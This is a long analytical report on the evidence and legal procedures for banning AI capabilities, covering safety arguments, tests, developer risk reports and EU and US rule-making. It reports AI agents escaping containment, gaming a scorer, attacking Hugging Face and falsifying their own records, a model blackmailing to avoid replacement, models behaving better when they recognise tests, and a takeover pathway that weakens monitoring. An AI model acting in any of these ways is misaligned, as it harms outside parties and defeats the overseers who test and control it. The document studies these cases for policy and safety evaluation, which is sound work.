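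The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument ignored the selection effect. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* describes their correction. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, so the Earth's rather late formation limits how frequent they can be. Their corrected figure, less than one in a trillion per year, was even lower than the original, so the physicists' conclusion still held. If Thomas is right, ignoring the selection effect may not have been a flaw. In that case the mistake was in the correction, which supports Ord and colleagues' general point almost as well.

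A sceptic can object that nobody can measure the other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Physicists' arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe could all have been wrong without the Earth being in any danger. Ord and colleagues respond by calculating how small this chance would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone who relies on so low a figure should defend it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a risk below 10^−40, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that low.

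Ord and colleagues' reasoning only has force where someone can describe how the harm would happen. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. But they argue that, without any plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks balance and give no reason to forbid dropping it.

The smaller the risk an AI developer claims, the more it matters that the safety case could be wrong. Suppose a regulator thinks the safety case has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would mean a 2% chance of a major attack. If the developer claims a risk of one in 1,000, the regulator's own estimate is about one in 500. If the developer claims one in a million, the estimate is still about one in 1,000. Beyond a certain point, smaller numbers from the same argument should not reassure anyone. A second argument that doesn't rely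 on the first would help much more. Someone who calculates a 95% chance of catastrophe has probably overestimated it for the same reason, since that argument may be flawed too.

### Capabilities, causal models and precursors

Regulators can use other evidence in place of observed harm: proof that a system can do something dangerous, a tested account of how harm would follow, or smaller failures in which some of the steps toward that harm have already occurred.

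A demonstrated capability is the easiest evidence to interpret. Kaur explains that a reproduced success settles whether a model can do something, a question that repeated failures can't settle. If a test wrongly reports success once in 100 trials, one success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100. But the test doesn't show how likely anyone is to use the ability, or whether defences would stop them.

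A causal model divides the catastrophe into steps that investigators can study separately, without producing the whole disaster. This can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose a harmful plan has four steps, and an AI agent must complete all of them in order. To show with 95% confidence that a run of the whole plan has less than a one in a million chance of success, testers would need three million failed runs. If they can start the agent at the beginning of each step, they need only 24 failed runs per step, or 96 in all.

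The saving holds only if every step is necessary, the agent has no other route, and it does no better in the real world than in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which developed the mathematics behind this calculation, also shows how much depends on the progress a failed attempt erases. In its example, a plan has four steps, with ten failures recorded at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of completing the plan might exceed 1%, compared with only 10 if it keeps its progress.

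A precursor event is a smaller failure or near miss that shows part of the path to a catastrophe. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the reactor core melted. American nuclear regulators have since estimated how likely core damage was in such events, given what had already gone wrong. They can do this because engineers know the remaining steps inside a reactor fairly well.

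### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI had a precursor event in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

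Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had tasks that happened to be impossible, and they were trying to trick the automatic scorer into passing their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that this was outside their task but carried on. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

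These findings are strong evidence that agents can escape an environment meant to contain them, combine their efforts without instructions, and harm an outsider in pursuit of a trivial goal. People had previously argued over these steps in theory. The message board also kept the agents' progress, so when one got stuck or its run ended, others could build on what it had found. A safety argument based on how often single agents fail would not have accounted for this, for the reason Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give.

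The break-in is much weaker evidence about the later steps to a catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got in one another's way and that the attack gained them nothing, because the real scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat. The models were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. To take control from people permanently, agents would have to pursue a lasting goal, keep themselves running while people tried to stop them, and gain power over things like weapons or factories.

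One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), thinks the remaining distance to a full AI takeover is short. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt like more than half of the way there. Cotra expects that within six months agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. From there they might recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its work, while governments come to depend on its systems. One reader asked what the mechanism would be and doubted that most of the obvious ones would be available so soon. Cotra's "more than half" is an impression of a distance nobody has measured, so a regulator can't turn it into a probability the way a nuclear engineer can.

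How useful a precursor is also depends on the investigation that follows it. OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to events up to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

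Under a rule that requires demonstrated harm, the break-in would support a ban on letting agents act freely on other people's computers, because it harmed Hugging Face. It wouldn't support a ban on superintelligence, for which it is only partial evidence. Under the plausible-hazard view, that evidence counts, but supporters of the ban would still have to argue for the steps it doesn't establish.

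### Whether large harms announce themselves

Sceptics of early bans can draw a more hopeful lesson from July, which is that large harms usually follow smaller ones and people respond to the smaller ones. After the break-in, OpenAI delayed some training, isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. If this pattern is usual, a government can wait for small harms and still act before a large one.

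In many kinds of disaster, smaller events outnumber larger ones. Suppose the number of cyberattacks that cost at least some amount falls in proportion to that amount. Then about one in 10,000 attacks costing at least $1 billion would cost at least $10 trillion, and that would also be the chance that the first such attack is that large. If the number falls more slowly, with the square root of the cost, the chance is one in 100. This pattern can also be used to check frightening forecasts, as Ord and colleagues suggest for risk estimates generally. Someone who predicts a $10 trillion attack should be able to say how many smaller ones to expect, and if those don't appear, the forecast is probably wrong.

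But warnings help only if somebody understands them. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what was going on, and the agents set up a new board within days of OpenAI rebuilding the affected system. NASA also had warnings before it launched *Challenger*. Engineers had found damage to the shuttle's rubber seals after earlier flights, and some argued against launching in the cold, but managers took the earlier safe returns as reassurance.

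*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* disaster to argue that when the possible loss is large enough, a low probability of it should be enough to stop. The shuttle engineers, like people assessing AI risk, had no large statistical trials to draw on and had to use judgment. One objection is that this standard would prohibit almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". That answer works only for readers who trust those estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust them.

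Some harms are also rarely medium-sized. If each person with a new disease infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case will reach about ten people and die out. At 1.1, it can spread through much of the population. A small change in the germ can therefore turn a minor outbreak into a pandemic, with few medium-sized outbreaks to warn of it. An AI that copied itself across the internet, or designed better successors without help, might follow the same pattern, though nobody has shown that one would. Concealment, which worries Cotra, is another exception. The July agents left a clear trail because they were trying to fool a scorer, but future agents that try to fool people might leave none.

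The sceptics' case is therefore strong for harms that grow gradually, such as fraud or attacks on individual companies, but weak for anything that spreads by itself or stays hidden.

### Blinding lasers and mirror bacteria

Governments have occasionally banned something before anyone used it. In October 1995, they adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army was known to have used such a weapon in battle, but a Chinese company was already offering one for sale and the US Army had been developing another.

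The evidence for banning blinding laser weapons came mostly from medicine. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of eye doctors, laser specialists and military experts. Doctors already knew from accidents that a laser can destroy part of the retina in a fraction of a second, and they had no effective treatment. Governments therefore knew that lasers could blind people and how the injury happened. They only had to predict that armies would use the weapons, which was easy to believe once manufacturers were advertising them. The ban is narrow because it defines blindness by a standard eyesight test, leaves lasers for measuring distance legal, and doesn't cover incidental blinding when soldiers use a permitted laser.

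Mirror bacteria are a harder case because none exist. Many of the molecules of life can take either of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would have the opposite form. In the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (December 2024), the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists said nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror cells. The group thought that making one was probably at least a decade away.

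Adamala and colleagues supported their call with a causal model, much of which biologists had tested in pieces. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and experiments had shown that the body has trouble breaking down mirror proteins and often doesn't produce antibodies against them. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect mirror ones. A mirror bacterium would need food it could digest, but ordinary bacteria can grow on some nutrients that have no handedness. These findings suggest that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies to stop it. Nobody has tested the whole model, and a mirror bacterium might grow too slowly to do much harm. Adamala and colleagues left the burden of showing this on anyone who wants to make one.

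Scientists can work on that question without creating the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. For superintelligence, researchers have no comparable set of parts to test separately, although the July break-in gave evidence about some of the steps. The two precedents also required giving up little. Armies kept their other lasers, and chemists can still make mirror molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell. Supporters of a ban on exploit-writing AI can cite both as examples of acting before the first disaster, but this ban would take a useful tool away from security teams.

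## Whether tests can prove an AI capability dangerous or safe

When a capability hasn't yet caused a catastrophe, most of the evidence for banning it has to come from tests. Kaur pointed out that a reproduced success proves a model has an ability, but repeated failures don't prove it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a set of security tests, CyberSecEval 2. The best model scored 5% on a group of tasks that involved exploiting a common kind of memory error, and the researchers thought that current language models were unlikely to substantially change hacking. Two months later, Google's Project Zero security team reported in *Project Naptime* (2024) that a model of the same generation had scored 100% on the same tasks. The team had given it several attempts, a debugger and other tools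 that a human researcher would use. An official who relied on the April result would have recorded the ability as absent.

When testers fail to find a dangerous ability, how much that should reassure anyone depends on how good the testers are. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can write exploits, and the testers fail to make it write one. If they would find the ability 90% of the time when a model has it, the chance that this model has it falls to about 9%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 41%.

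Successes can mislead too. The answer may have been in the training data, a tester may have given too much help, or the scoring program may have a bug. These mistakes are easier to correct, because another laboratory can set a new version of the task and check whether the model succeeds again.

### Benchmarks, expert testers and trials with novices

Evaluators usually start with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), for instance, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The model's score is strong evidence of its knowledge but weaker evidence of what a person could do with its advice.

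Benchmarks also become less useful once models get nearly everything right, because the score can't show whether a model is slightly above a danger line or far beyond it. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is interprets the company's report.

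In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers spend days trying to get dangerous help out of a model. Unlike a benchmark, they can follow up a surprising answer and notice a subtle error that would ruin a plan. But the result depends on who the company hired and how long they had. A second team may find something different, so a court would have trouble treating one team's failure to get dangerous help as a measurement.

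A randomised trial comes closest to measuring marginal risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on one in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus, using either chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that chatbots made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

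Neither a regulator nor a developer could prove much with this trial. The range of plausible effects includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling of the completion rate. If chatbots had doubled that rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting it.

The answer also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that can be solved on a computer, and those with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those without. If a legislator banned "significant uplift" without naming the task, each side could cite the study that suited it.

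### Decisions to treat a model as dangerous without proof

AI companies have already had to act on evidence like this. In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The policy in effect reversed the burden of proof, because Anthropic had to treat a model as above this threshold unless the company could show it was below.

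The rule mattered when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had asked small groups of people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic had roughly estimated that the risk would stay acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, but each group had only eight to ten people, so it judged the result too close to dismiss. It released the model with the stronger protections, including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic called this precautionary and provisional, and said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

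OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic's trial showed that a model could improve a written plan. Neither company proved that a novice could go on to make a weapon. Both strengthened their protections because they were uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues note that several developers did the same in 2025, but both still released their products. Adding a filter costs a company much less than giving up a model, so these decisions are a weak precedent for banning a capability whenever nobody can rule out danger.

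The decisions also depended on the safeguards working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had missed a gap in its filters for eleven months, and it raised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk.

By late 2026 Anthropic's policy committed the company to less when evidence was missing. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version had dropped unilateral promises to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

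### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's evidence

METR has repeatedly agreed that Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk while finding the company's argument for this weak. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model wasn't capable enough to do much damage.

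Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, so its finding about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. A developer that must prove safety before release can't use evidence that emerges only afterward.

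The October 2026 review concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the catastrophic risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

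The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their criticism shows that a developer with complete access to its own models had failed to convince reviewers with its evidence, even though they agreed with its conclusion. It doesn't show that the models were misaligned, because the reviewers were judging the company's evidence.

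Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates part of the difficulty. It claims that severe, hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each support at most "unlikely" by themselves. If the four were independent and each cut the odds by a factor of three, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But one relies on experience with earlier models, which is reassuring only if Anthropic's tests would have exposed a problem in those models. If the other three share that weakness, all four together may provide little more evidence than one alone.

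METR's agreement rested mainly on limited capabilities, and by November it had evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster.

### Models that recognise a test

Some evidence now supports Cohen and colleagues' worry that an agent might behave well only during tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They also found that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, because real users bring problems and tools that the testers didn't think of.

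In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in an invented company where a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

Those figures don't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. The model may have written that the scenario was fake in runs where it was already inclined to refuse. Later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave stronger causal evidence. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

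Such behaviour makes a clean result less useful to a regulator. The testers in the earlier example would find an ability 90% of the time. If a model that had the ability recognised half of the tests and hid it in those, they would find it only 45% of the time, and a clean result would still leave a 35% chance that the model had it.

The *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, takes this worry further, arguing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act without human control. It supports this claim with argument rather than measurement, and the claim is too broad when applied to tests of ability. A tester can reward a model for writing a working exploit, and the exploit works whatever the model believes about the test. The argument is much more persuasive for tests of aims, because a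 model may behave well in a test either because its aims are good or because it recognises the test.

### A threshold met on expectation

METR's November assessment examined the pace of a company's own progress, which companies can measure more directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

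Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR was also uncertain how well these scores reflect abilities outside well-specified tasks.

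The public can't check much of this and has to trust METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be sincere, since a description of how to accelerate AI research would be useful to competitors.

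Even the unredacted part depended on data that only a developer has. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

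The figure mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. To meet it, the company must observe or expect two years of normal progress in one year, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

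The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific significance when the uncertainty runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it could decide a legal case. A regulator that had to prove the acceleration exceeded 2 would probably have lost, and so would a developer that had to prove it did not.

Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's research as a whole, while the earlier statement concerns a single model.

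Zinner gives a good reason to count expectations. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them will recognise an acceleration late. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that this had happened to it. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen.

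Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American companies are liable for misleading statements in the documents they use to sell shares, which may be why investors got the information first. Meeting the threshold didn't require the company to stop anything. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications, and its policy includes plans to record critical development work and carry out systematic alignment assessments.

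### Who loses while the tests are unclear

Given this evidence, whoever carries the burden of proof will often fail to meet it, and the result will depend on the default.

| Rule | What tests can offer now | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm or marginal risk | Laboratory trials too small to tell a doubling from no effect | No ban |
| Plausible hazard | Reproduced successes at hacking, but little on hidden aims | A ban on exploit-writing, but probably not on suspected misalignment |
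| Developer proves safety | Arguments from limited capabilities, which weaken as models improve | No release of the most capable models |
| Rights violation | For sexual deepfakes, a regulator can try to reproduce the forbidden output | A ban if the output appears and the safeguards are clearly poor |
| Graded standard | Estimates of risk on both sides of the threshold | A temporary ban, if the tests will improve enough |

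A regulator has an easier case when a law requires proof only that a capability exists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court gave federal judges several questions to ask before admitting scientific testimony, including whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, and what its error rate is. An exploit that three laboratories have reproduced on a fresh copy of a program would do well on all of these. An expert who testified that a model had no hidden aims couldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how often current tests miss them.

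Agencies don't have to follow *Daubert* when they write rules, but a company that challenges a ban would raise the same weaknesses. It could also argue that the laboratories tested a model with special tools that ordinary customers don't have. A statute could prevent much of that dispute by specifying the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power that count.

A reversed burden has the opposite problem. If the October review had decided whether Anthropic could release a model, a strict official would have refused permission even though METR thought the risk was low. A lenient official might have accepted METR's best guess, but the developer would then have got permission without proving much. Safety cases organise the existing evidence better but don't supply what is missing. Cohen and colleagues would add that for some agents nobody can supply it.

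Poor tests also weaken the case for a temporary ban. In the earlier example of the exploit-writing model, a six-month ban with perfect tests was worthwhile if the probability of an attack was above about 0.5%. If the tests would catch only one dangerous model in ten, the threshold rises to about 5%, the same as for a permanent ban. A government that bans a capability while waiting for evidence therefore needs some reason to think it will get that evidence.

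### Access rights and better methods

Much of the uncertainty comes from secrecy and small budgets, which governments can change. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic kept from the public, so a regulator could see it too. Regulators already handle trade secrets from drug companies and banks. Congress could start without a new law by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested and Mowshowitz recommends.

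Access for outside evaluators is already improving voluntarily. Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are better than those of the misalignment review that same month.

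Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that this kind of access amounts to oversight. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and any authority it has inside Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The November assessment gives the complaint some support. Bot Mutiny reports that while the work was under way, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member also received and declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed both facts and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. A statutory right of entry, like the one bank supervisors have, would remove that threat.

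Better methods would help most with testing for capabilities. The biology trial would need about 630 volunteers, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate. Governments could afford a trial that size, but models would keep changing while it ran. For misalignment, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release, which can miss what the company does with its models internally.

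Evaluators can also measure how often they miss abilities that a model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether they could bring it out without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. A regulator could require evaluators to pass such trials blind before their negative results counted as evidence, which would give a court something like an error rate. A model that had learned to hide an ability without being deliberately trained to do so might be harder to expose than the models in these trials.

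Progress on testing for hidden aims looks slower. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks companies report. Cotra worries that plans for outsiders to verify safety claims are ahead of the science, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Giving inspectors access to everything the developer knows wouldn't settle whether a model has hidden aims, because the developer doesn't know enough either.

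## How fast regulators can add to a list or remove from it

Most prohibited lists take much longer than a few days to change, and the speed depends mainly on who has the legal power to change them. If officials could change a list within days, weak tests would matter less, because officials could add a capability as soon as a second laboratory reproduced it and remove it if the result turned out to be a mistake.

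### Why the Commission can change Annex III but not Article 5

EUR-Lex's *Article 290* (2016), a treaty rule, lets Parliament and the Council empower the European Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and only the legislature can decide the essential elements.

The treaty doesn't define "essential". *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* (den Heijer and Tauschinsky, 2013) discusses how the EU's Court of Justice dealt with that problem in a 2012 judgment about patrols at sea. The Council had used a simplified procedure to adopt rules that let border guards stop ships, detain the people on board and take them to another country. The Court annulled the rules, holding that political choices belong to the legislature and that powers which interfere so much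 with fundamental rights need the legislature's involvement. The case arose under an older system, but Chamon (2013) points out that the same line now separates laws from delegated acts.

By that reasoning, a complete ban on a kind of AI looks essential, because it is a political choice that restricts people's rights. Legislators didn't try to delegate changes to Article 5, so no court has decided whether they could have. For Annex III, they made the main political choices by fixing the eight areas and the level of risk, and left the individual uses to the Commission.

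To add a use under *Article 7*, the Commission must show that it belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider eleven factors, including how much people depend on the system's output, whether they can opt out, how easily someone could reverse a bad result, and how much good the system does. It consults experts from every member state, adopts the act, and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, either can object within three months and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

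Blocking a new entry requires a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither objects, the entry takes effect. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, or let it expire in 2029 by opposing its automatic renewal. The Commission's duty to review both lists every year ends when that power does.

The Commission can only propose a bill to amend Article 5, so a new ban fails if legislators do nothing. The original bans took almost four years, from proposal in April 2021 to application in February 2025. The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes was much quicker, but only because legislators were already considering a suitable bill. *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis) notes that the prohibited list has no "agile" way to change as technology and social preferences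 do, although it adds that frequent changes may be unlikely.

The faster route would not help with the exploit-writing model. Annex III lists uses that a provider intends, and none of its eight areas covers finding flaws in other people's software. Adding a ninth area takes legislation, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028. Even if the model fit one of the areas, Annex III would regulate it without banning it.

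The European Commission can move faster by interpreting the existing bans broadly. In its first review, it thought the most harmful therapy chatbots and addictive designs might already fall under the bans on manipulation and exploitation. It can publish this interpretation in guidelines without a vote, but courts don't have to follow it.

### Rule-making in the United States

American agencies usually make rules through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, invites written comments (typically for 30 to 60 days), and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. These steps alone could take a few months, but the agency also has to gather evidence before it proposes anything and answer every significant comment afterwards, because a court may strike down the rule if it doesn't. In 2009 the Government Accountability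 Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it reviewed had taken about four years on average. The quickest took about a year.

An agency can skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The aviation regulator does this when it discovers a dangerous fault in an aircraft already in service. Courts read the exception narrowly, since any agency that wants to act quickly could claim it. But Congress can waive the need to show good cause by writing the waiver into law in advance. The Attorney General can issue certain drug rules immediately without showing good cause, then take comments and hold a hearing, under a note in Counsel Stack's *Schedules of controlled substances*. Congress could write the same provision into an AI law.

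Agencies have less room to apply old laws in new ways than they used to. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term. Judges must respect that choice, but they still check that the agency has stayed within the limits of its discretion and reasoned properly.

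Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs "clear congressional authorization" before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the EPA could not use a general provision on air pollution to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to ban a class of frontier models under a general consumer protection law would probably lose in court for the same reason. American regulators can therefore ban an AI capability quickly only if Congress has already clearly given them that power.

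### Seven additions to the rules

The cases below come from AI, drugs, finance and weapons. Some involve restrictions short of a ban. American rules, for example, require consent for AI voices and an export licence for mapping software.

| Case | Trigger | Legal power | Proof required | Time to effect | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI voices in robocalls (US, 2024) | Fake calls from "President Biden", 21 January | 1991 law on automated calls | A cloned voice is an "artificial" voice | 18 days after the calls | None |
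| Emergency drug scheduling (US) | A new drug of abuse | Controlled Substances Act | "Imminent hazard to the public safety" | At least 30 days after notice | 2 years, plus up to 1 |
| Temporary class drug orders (UK) | A new drug of abuse | Misuse of Drugs Act, as amended in 2011 | Actual or likely misuse that could be harmful | About a month for the first order | 1 year |
| AI software for analysing satellite images (US, 2020) | No single event | Holding category in the export rules | Significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons | Day of publication | 1 year, renewable |
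| Sale of binary options to retail investors (EU, 2018) | Widespread losses | EU financial markets regulation | Significant concern about investor protection that other rules don't address | 97 days after announcement | 3 months, renewable |
| ChatGPT (Italy, 2023) | Leak of users' data, 20 March | EU data protection law | Apparent breach of that law | 10 days after the leak | When the authority lifts the order |
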